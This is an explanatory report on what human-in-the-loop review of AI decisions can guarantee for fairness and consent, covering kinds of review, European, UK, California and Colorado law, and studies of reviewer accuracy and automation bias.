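# What human-in-the-loop review can and cannot guarantee for fairness and consent in AI decisions

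## What is human-in-the-loop review, and what is it meant to protect?

In human-in-the-loop review, or human review for short, a person examines an AI system's output in an individual case and has the power to change the result, before or after it takes effect. Lenders, hospitals, employers, courts and welfare offices use it in decisions about people. Many laws and official policies call for it, and organisations often cite it in response to worries that an AI system will make mistakes or discriminate.

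For example, a woman applies online to borrow £8,000. The lender's AI system uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate a 14 per cent chance that she will fail to repay. The lender's limit is 10 per cent, so the system recommends refusal. A reviewer, usually an employee of the lender, then checks the case. He sees the score, the main factors behind it and the application, and notices that the income figure covers four months of parental leave, after which she returned to full salary. He can confirm the refusal or override it by making a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. He overrides it, and she gets the loan.

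The lender here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. If nobody had opened her file, the refusal would have been a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human involvement. The same would be true if the reviewer had clicked "confirm" without reading it, though legal tests of meaningful involvement vary.

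### When a person can act

In that story the reviewer stood between the recommendation and the letter. Other arrangements put a person somewhere else, and people call most of them "human in the loop" too. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. They call the person a gate if the process stops until somebody approves, and a switch if it runs by default and somebody may step in. If the reviewer is off sick, for example, no letters go out with a gate, while all of them go out with a switch. An older scale of automation levels had placed the two at adjacent steps. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those steps.

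A gate is human review of every case before the decision takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates gates as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that they turn into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

With a switch, usually called "on the loop" review, a person supervises the system and intervenes only in exceptional cases. The lender's system sends out decisions by itself while a supervisor watches a screen and can stop a letter or halt the whole run. This saves a lot of labour, but it depends on the supervisor staying alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's summary of a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority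 (FCA), lists five levels of AI autonomy, two of which match the gate and the switch. At the gate, an "approver" signs off key steps that the AI has prepared. At the switch, an "observer" monitors while the AI carries out approved actions.

Under selective review, the lender sends only some cases to a person, for example those on which the AI is least certain. The rest go straight to a decision letter. If the rule selects only scores near the 10 per cent limit, say between 9 and 11, nobody opens the file of the woman with 14, and her parental leave goes unnoticed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases. The system may not detect that a case is beyond its competence, and even when it registers high uncertainty, it may have no mechanism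 for passing the case on.

Human appeal comes last. A person reviews the case only after an adverse decision, and only if the decision subject asks. The EU's new consumer credit directive creates a roughly similar right. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers can obtain human intervention whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Mondaq reports that this includes an explanation, a chance for consumers to give their point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) gave 20 November 2026 as the date from which member states had to apply the directive.

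Applicants can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal against. The EDPS points out that people may not be aware that an automated system has judged them. Even those who know may not spot a mistake. In an experiment for the FCA's *Research Note* on AI in credit decisions, participants had to find errors caused by either wrong data or flaws in the algorithm's logic. The style of explanation significantly affected how well they could judge the decisions.

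| Kind of review | When a person can act | Which cases a person sees | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case in advance | After the recommendation, before it takes effect | All | No decision goes out |
| Supervision with intervention on exceptions | While the system is deciding | Those the supervisor picks out | The AI's decision stands |
| Selective review | Before the decision takes effect | Those that meet the selection rule | Selected cases wait; the rest go out |
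| Human appeal | After an adverse decision | Those where the decision subject asks | The AI's decision stands |

Human review, as used here, excludes checking past decisions in bulk and setting limits in advance, such as a ban on using postcodes, because neither reopens an individual case. Both can improve later decisions, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count work on aggregate data as a separate layer of human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, similarly limits "human oversight" to human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision.

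### What people hope it will protect

According to Green, who collected 41 policies on the public sector's use of algorithms, policymakers hope to combine the accuracy and consistency of a machine with the discretion of a person who can see the individual case. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who want a human involved rarely say what the human is supposed to do, so nobody can tell whether adding one has worked. They list nine possible roles. For decisions about people, and for irreversible actions, five aims matter most.

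The most obvious aim of human review is to reduce errors and prevent catastrophes. Crootof and colleagues put ordinary mistakes under "corrective" roles and emergencies under "resilience", with the example of a pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive. Separating the two helps because a reviewer who catches most of the errors in loan decisions is still useful, while even one missed nosedive can be catastrophic.

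Crootof and colleagues also list preventing discrimination, which they call "bias correction". Facial recognition has had a higher error rate for Black women than for White men, and they suggest that concern about such disparities may have led lawmakers in the EU and Colorado to ask for a person to verify the system's matches.

A third aim is a fair hearing. People who lose out on a decision want reasons and a chance to tell someone their side. Crootof and colleagues treat this as partly a matter of legitimacy and partly one of dignity. They acknowledge that a human who gives reasons may make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons are accurate.

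Consent, the fourth aim, has no place of its own among the nine roles. Dignity comes nearest, since Crootof and colleagues tie it to self-determination, but respecting somebody's dignity while deciding about her is a different thing from having her permission to do so. (They call their list illustrative, so the gap is not an argument that consent doesn't matter.)

The remaining aim is an acceptable distribution of harm, which includes the errors, delays, costs and blame that result from an AI deployment. A system can make fewer errors in total and still shift them onto people who were not harmed before. Crootof and colleagues mention this possibility only in a footnote. Some of the blame can also fall on the reviewer.

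Other roles on the list serve none of these aims. A human may be there to protect jobs or to slow the machine down. A human may also be a "stand-in", there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now play this role.

### Fairness and consent

"Fairness" covers at least three different demands in these debates, and a lender can meet one while failing another.

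A group disparity is a difference between groups in how often they get an outcome or suffer an error, for instance if the lender turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Fairness between groups means that no group is worse off in this way without a good reason. Statisticians have several competing measures of it.

Fairness to the individual means that the decision fits the facts of the person's own case. *Humans in the Loop* gives the example of a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions will be available. That assumption is fine for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for this. The same article contrasts this individualised fairness with treating like cases alike, and the two conflict more often than one might expect. The reviewer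 who made allowance for parental leave was fair to that applicant, but if a colleague refuses another parent with the same figures, the office has treated like cases differently. Green traces the tension to an old problem of public administration, in which officials must follow rules to treat everyone equally but must also respond to each case. He cites the view that no objective solution exists.

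Fairness of procedure concerns how the lender reached the decision, including whether the applicant knew about it, could give her side, received reasons, and could contest the result before someone with the power to change it. This is separate from whether the decision was correct, so even a fair procedure can end in a wrong refusal.

Consent differs from all of these because it is permission that the decision subject gives beforehand. It must be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. For the loan, this means the applicant knows that an AI system will score her and what data it will use, and she can say no without losing access to something she cannot reasonably do without. Her permission covers only this use of her data, and she can take it back. One in five UK adults are already open to AI making decisions for them, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services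 (The Mills Review)*, but this general openness is not consent, because it gives no particular lender permission for anything.

The word "consent" can be confusing here because it also has a technical meaning in the study of automation. In the early 1990s, aviation researchers wrote of "management by consent", an approach that requires the pilot's involvement. The term refers to the pilot's consent, not the passengers'. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a recommendation consents on behalf of the lender.

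### What a guarantee would be

Suppose the lender tells applicants that human review guarantees fair decisions. Read strictly, this means that every decision is fair, so a single unfair refusal breaks the promise. Read statistically, it means that decisions are fairer on average with the reviewers than without them, and that somebody has measured the difference. Read procedurally, it means only that a person opened each file and pressed a button, and that a log proves it, even if the decisions were unfair.

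The right reading depends on the aim. A measured average improvement is worth having for everyday credit errors, but it offers little reassurance about an irreversible disaster. Consent cannot be averaged, since a lender with permission from most of its applicants still lacks it from the others. A hearing comes closest to being a matter of procedure, though it is a poor hearing if the person conducting it cannot change the outcome.

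Official and academic definitions mostly judge oversight by its results, not by whether a procedure was followed. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: a person takes over when the system fails, detects and overrides wrong outputs, or relies on the system to the right degree, so that the two together do better than either alone.

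These are statistical standards, and neither a log of approvals nor a high number of overrides can show that a system meets them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a need for frequent human intervention as a sign of a deficient system, which should not be used until its makers have dealt with the risks. On this view, oversight is not a "silver bullet" and cannot replace sound design.

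Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the loop metaphor makes it hard to see which of these things is being offered. They model the title word on "greenwashing" and use it for language that shows a system in the best possible light and leaves out the uncomfortable facts. Part of their case is that the metaphor comes from robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a human supervisor can join the circuit. In a loan decision, information comes in from many places and a decision goes out, but nothing routinely flows back to the sources. In everyday speech, a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is only keeping you informed and doesn't normally expect you to act. The same phrase can therefore describe a reviewer who controls the outcome or one who only receives a copy.

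The phrase also comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise the action, and to machine learning, where human feedback is used for training. Wilson and colleagues accept that the training process is a loop, but say nobody designed it for oversight.

The argument about robotics is perhaps the weaker half. Many useful terms began as loose metaphors, and Baum and Laux give this one an exact meaning by asking whether any decision could be issued without the human. But their definition covers only the person's position in the process, and the main complaint is that readers take a statement about position for a statement about results. Baum and Laux agree that being in the loop doesn't guarantee oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision,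 and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. How often the phrase misleads people is an open question. Wilson and colleagues don't measure it, but propose surveys and fieldwork to study what reviewers do and what happens to decision subjects, whom hardly anyone thinks of as being "in the loop". The test they suggest applies however often people are misled. It asks what effect the deployer claims the human has, and whether any work supports that claim.

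### A lender with 10,000 applications

To apply that test to a whole office instead of one file, suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications, 5,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. The AI system recommends approving or refusing each one. Reviewers read the files one at a time and can override any recommendation. At ten minutes per file, reading them all takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a month's work for ten people. The lender could save most of that time by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases, or only the refusals that applicants complain about.

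The lender may mistakenly refuse somebody who would have repaid, or approve somebody who won't. A bad approval hurts both lender and borrower, and it shows up in the accounts as missed payments. A wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, who goes without the money or pays more for it elsewhere, but it doesn't show up in the accounts because the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

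The lender is a poor model for irreversible catastrophes, such as a hospital giving a fatal dose, because a lender can usually reverse a wrongful refusal a week later.

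## What does the law count as human review?

The law where the lender does business determines whether it needs those reviewers and what they must do for a court or regulator to count their work as human review. In some places, using a reviewer frees the lender from other duties. In others, a statute requires a reviewer or lets a refused applicant ask for one.

Green collected 41 policies that show how governments have written such rules for public bodies. They include statutes, bills, official guidance, and papers on controversial American risk tools used in criminal justice and child protection. Twenty, all legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stress the discretion of the judge or caseworker to depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" human input from someone who understands the system, can overrule it and doesn't rely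 on it too heavily. Green found the documents through searches, academic papers and news stories, so 20 out of 41 is not an estimate of how common the "solely" approach is worldwide.

Green argues that rules requiring human review legitimise flawed systems. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". If reviewers can't do what the rule expects of them, agencies can still use the tool, but without the safeguard that review was meant to provide. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame a junior employee. Green also found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those who discuss the evidence usually express doubts.

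Experiments are needed to show how well people review AI decisions. Green's claim that human review legitimizes bad systems holds only if governments would otherwise have dropped or repaired them, and the wording of 41 documents can't show that. Some agencies would probably have bought the same software with no reviewer at all, and in those cases even a weak check might be an improvement. But Green is right that under many of these laws, having a human involved changes what a deployer may do, whether or not it changes any decisions.

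### The word "solely" in European law

The best-known example is Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by another law, and explicit consent. A deployer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

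Suppose the lender's reviewer opens the file with the 14 per cent score, glances at it for twenty seconds and clicks "confirm". On a literal reading of Article 22, the decision was not solely automated because a human took part, so the article doesn't apply. This token review then takes away the applicant's right under the article to demand a human who will listen to her.

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that a deployer can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, however, and someone still has to find out what the reviewer actually did.

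The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the lending decisions. On that account, only the bank had made a decision, but it couldn't explain the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

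After SCHUFA, adding a person at the last step no longer settles whether a decision is automated, because a court can ask how far that person relied on the score. The judges did not say how much reliance is too much. A bank that follows the score in 99 per cent of cases surely relies on it too much, but one that follows it in 70 per cent might not. The judges' reasoning also depended on the score passing from one company to another. Where a lender does its own scoring, the question is still, as it was before SCHUFA, whether its reviewer did anything.

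Courts in Amsterdam have had to answer that question for ride-hailing drivers. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account that staff on a risk team examined such cases and that two of them had to agree, so it found no solely automated decision. In April 2023 the court of appeal disagreed. Uber had not shown that the staff's part amounted to much more than a symbolic act. It had not explained what qualifications they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. Two courts thus looked at the same arrangement and disagreed, largely over how much proof to demand from the company. (The case against Ola, a rival service, was easier. The district court found that Ola deducted money from drivers' earnings with no human intervention at all.)

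### Designing for oversight, and Britain's rewrite

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is mainly a rule about design. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Providers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

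Article 14 doesn't give people a right to have a person read their file. A supervisor who watches a screen and can halt the run may satisfy it, even if she never opens the application from the woman on parental leave. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The wording on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because knowing about a bias doesn't cure it and the article doesn't say how much over-reliance makes oversight ineffective. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

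Britain, where the lender in the example operates, has amended its version of the GDPR. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, the deployer must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling (automated evaluation of the person). The twenty-second reviewer would almost certainly fail this test, but failing matters less than it did under the old article, which banned solely automated decisions with exceptions. The new articles allow most of them as long as the deployer tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition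 could change again without a new act.

### California's reviewer

California's privacy regulations, which start to bind users of automated decision tools on 1 January 2027, cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This means that the business uses the tool's output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

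If she meets all three, the business is exempt from the regulations' duties to give advance notice of the tool, explain afterwards how it worked, and offer an opt-out or human appeal. This exemption is a sensible incentive if the review is genuine. But the business is the first judge of that, and the definition sets no minimum review time and no presumption against a reviewer who always agrees with the tool. The privacy law also doesn't cover many smaller firms. A separate California statute, SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal at work.

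### Colorado's presumption

Colorado sets a lower threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers a tool if it "materially influences" a decision about matters such as work, housing, lending or public benefits. The tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The act may therefore cover a tool even when a person makes the final decision. It largely exempts health care organisations subject to federal privacy law, except as employers, and treats insurers subject to the state's existing insurance rules as compliant.

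An output's influence on a reviewer can't be observed directly, so the attorney general had to decide what would count as evidence of it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August. The stricter one exempts an output only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", which a deployer could show, for instance, by proving that the reviewer recorded a judgment before seeing the score. The looser one could exempt an output if other information played a significantly larger role. The difference matters most in close cases. If the score decides the outcome after a reviewer has studied an application carefully, the stricter standard covers the decision but the looser one may not.

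The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes material influence whenever the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut this by showing that the reviewer independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. These requirements are close to those in the looser August proposal, with time added. Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The state presumes that the score influenced her, but she can probably rebut this "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review", though not if she simply hires the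 top name on the list.

A decision that departs from the AI's output also counts as evidence in the deployer's favor. It is reasonable evidence that the reviewer was free to disagree, but not that her decision was correct. We can learn little from it about a colleague who agreed with the AI's score in another case.

The presumption has the odd effect of offering an appeal mainly to people whose first review was poor, as California's regulations also do. If a lender in Denver refuses an applicant and then proves that its reviewer worked independently, the tool did not materially influence the decision, so the act gives her no right to a second review. If the lender's proof fails, she can ask for one. But she can hardly tell from outside how good her first review was.

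She can then request a review by a trained person. Under the statute, the reviewer must be able to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". That last condition is hard to check in a single file, because a reviewer who agrees out of habit records the same decision as one who agrees after thought. The adopted rules partly address this by banning AI assistance during the review. According to Staney, the deployer has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to finish the review.

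A company can also refuse a review, because the act requires one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* says the August draft reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs.

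| Law | What triggers it | What the reviewer must do and be able to change | Who must show that review was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Consider the relevant data, with authority to change the decision (guidelines) | The deployer, as Uber found |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part in the decision; ministers may specify more | The deployer, under its general duty to demonstrate compliance |
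| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system, whatever the human's role | Understand the system, and be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it | The provider, for the design; the deployer must assign competent people |
| California privacy regulations | A tool that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, and be able to change the decision | No presumption either way |
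| Colorado SB 26-189 and rules | An output that materially influences a decision | For an appeal: consider primary evidence without AI help, and be able to override | The deployer, if it saw a score and wants to rebut the presumption |

These tests do address the problem of the reviewer who only clicks "confirm", and most of them are newer than Green's survey. They do less to address his other worry, that a trained and honest reviewer with plenty of time may still fail to improve the decisions. The tests cover the reviewer's knowledge, powers and conduct, but none requires a deployer to measure whether decisions are more accurate or fairer with the reviewer than without.

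### The argument over Colorado's repeal

Colorado's act also replaced a 2024 state law aimed directly at algorithmic discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* lists three duties that the new act dropped: to report known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination to the attorney general, to carry out impact assessments, and to have a risk management policy. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* also lists a general duty of reasonable care. The old law never took effect, so nobody knows whether those duties would have reduced any disparities.

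Supporters of the change argue first that it is more workable. DCI's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* records complaints that the 2024 law was too complex and burdensome, and says that legislators tried to amend it in 2025, failed, and postponed it instead. Review on request appears to take much less staff time than reviewing every file. If the lender refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants and one in ten of those refused asks for review, there are 300 cases. At half an hour each, they take 150 hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for reading every file.

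Supporters can also say that discrimination is still as illegal as it was before. Under the new act, deployers and developers can both be liable for it under the state's existing discrimination laws, and courts divide the fault between them. A contract that shifts a company's own liability for discrimination onto the other party is generally void. Neither using an AI tool nor complying with the act is a defence. These rules may help someone who can prove discrimination more than an impact assessment kept on file would.

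Business groups nevertheless object to what remains. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, points out that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's and warns that it could disrupt routine operations. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state has published no quantitative estimate of the costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The groups have a point about paperwork, because a lender that wants to rebut the presumption needs notes on every file in which a reviewer saw a score, including files that nobody complains about. Two extra minutes on each of 10,000 files comes to about 330 hours, more than twice the time the appeals would take.

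However, the case against the repeal seems stronger on discrimination. Existing law helps people who already suspect discrimination and can gather evidence. A woman refused a loan sees only her own letter and can't know how the lender treated 5,000 other people. An impact assessment would have made the lender examine its system before anyone complained, whereas the new right to review begins only after a complaint. The state could have kept both. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other advocacy organisations pressed for stronger rules in October 2026, but rules can't restore duties that the legislature has repealed.

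Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can act on violations of the new rights, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix them, and the act creates no new right to sue. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Enforcement may also be delayed. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the earlier law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and Staney reports that a court order in the case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

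## Which mistakes can a reviewer catch, and does that include catastrophes?

A reviewer can meet all these legal tests, and the lender may still make more wrong decisions than it would without her. Whether that happens depends on how many of the system's mistakes she notices and how often she overrules it when it is right.

### What a person can add

The reviewer who noticed the four months of parental leave may well have been worse than the system at predicting who repays, but he knew one fact that the score left out, and in that file it was enough to catch the mistake. Other facts are too recent or too local for the model to include. If the biggest employer in town announced this morning that it is closing, a reviewer who reads the news knows something about fifty pending applications that isn't in last month's payment data.

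A technical fault at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overruled many of the faulty scores. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) mostly criticizes the EU's reliance on human oversight, but cites this study as a reason not to abandon it.

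A reviewer may also be able to stop a whole batch of decisions. Suppose a payroll company changes its file format and the lender's system starts to read some salaries as zero. A reviewer who sees three nurses listed with no income in one morning can ask the post room to hold the letters. This may prevent hundreds of wrongful refusals, including many in files she would never have opened.

### The error rate after review

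To set these benefits against the harm a reviewer can do, let e be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. She misses a share e(1 − d) of all cases and creates new errors in a share (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

This counts every mistake as equally bad. It also assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right decision, which holds for the lender because it can only approve or refuse.

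Suppose the lender's system is wrong in 5 per cent of its 10,000 cases, and the reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors but overturn 2 per cent of the correct recommendations. They catch 300 of the 500 errors and miss 200, but they also wrongly overturn 190 correct recommendations, so the total falls from 500 errors to 390. At ten minutes a file, the reviewers work about 15 hours for each error avoided, which is a lot of time but perhaps worth it.

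Now the lender buys a better system, wrong in only 0.5 per cent of cases, and keeps the same reviewers. They catch 30 of its 50 errors but wrongly overturn 199 of its 9,950 correct recommendations. Their review raises the total from 50 errors to 219, or about 2.2 per cent of cases. The reviewers are as good at their job as before, but they have far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct recommendations to overturn.

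Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when reviewers catch as many errors as they create, so that ed = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives f/(d + f), which is 0.02/0.62 here, or about 3.2 per cent. If the system is wrong less often than that, these reviewers create more errors than they catch. Equivalently, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. With the first system, 300 of 490 overrides were right, and with the second, only 30 of 229 were.

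f would probably fall below 2 per cent, because a sensible reviewer who learns that the new system is nearly always right will overrule it less. But to break even, she would have to wrongly override only about 0.3 per cent of correct recommendations and still catch 60 per cent of the errors. Deferring more often is likely to lower d as well as f.

### Experts with recent AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), for years the standard reference on this question, is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when the human was better alone, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The lender's two systems follow the same pattern.

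Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure rests on 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The tasks vary widely, so we can't predict from either average what will happen in a loan office.

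Medicine has better evidence, because experts do the work and someone usually knows the right answer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, four weeks apart, once with AI advice and once without. Their accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the AI and 91.7 per cent with it. The AI alone was right 97.7 per cent of the time. In the 5,264 readings made with AI advice, the pathologists disagreed with the AI roughly 370 times, and were right in 26 of those.

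Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The AI's own accuracy was 87.5 per cent, according to the published counts, although it ran on Llama 4 Scout, far from the strongest model available.

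Both studies report enough detail to fill in the formula.

| Case | AI alone wrong (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Wrong with a person deciding | Person alone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's first system (invented) | 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% | not specified |
| Lender's better system (invented) | 0.5% | 60% | 2% | 2.2% | not specified |
| Pathologists, Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | 22% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
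| Physicians, Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% | 29.2% |

The invented reviewers perform better than the real ones. With the real rates, a check would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24 per cent of cases. Both studies give that figure, presumably by coincidence. Some systems have error rates above it. Guo and colleagues' model, used to predict whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes, was wrong for 103 of 386 patients from routine practice, or about 27 per cent. A pathologist's check might well help there, though nobody has measured d and f for that task.

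In both studies, doctors with AI assistance did much better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. A hospital needs the first comparison to decide whether to buy the software, and the second to decide whether a doctor must approve each output.

Other trials give a less stark picture. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it before scored 85 per cent and those who saw it after scored 82 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90 per cent, not significantly different, so the clinicians' involvement did no clear harm. The AI's answers also seemed to shift towards the clinician's when it was shown that answer first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, so an AI second opinion may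 partly repeat the first.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 American physicians on real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good advice that the AI had given them. If they had added all of it to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or the AI's. So the physicians knew things that the AI missed, but leaving out its good advice lowered their scores by more than their corrections raised them.

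Radiologists have made the same mistake. According to a report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard gave 227 of them AI assistance with chest X-rays and found no average improvement, because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. This mistake, called automation neglect, raises f.

In these experiments, the person and the machine mostly worked from the same slides, images or written case, which takes away a reviewer's main advantage. A family doctor can examine the patient, remember her mother's illness, or ask why she stopped taking the tablets. Nobody in the pathology trial had outside information like the parental leave. The results therefore don't justify removing the doctor from hospital decisions. They apply best to offices where the reviewer sees only what the system saw, which probably includes many loan and benefits offices.

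### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-known reason for a low d. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

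Telling reviewers to check the evidence may not solve this. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, but the physicians had read the sources and still gave up right answers because the evidence for the wrong one looked good. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

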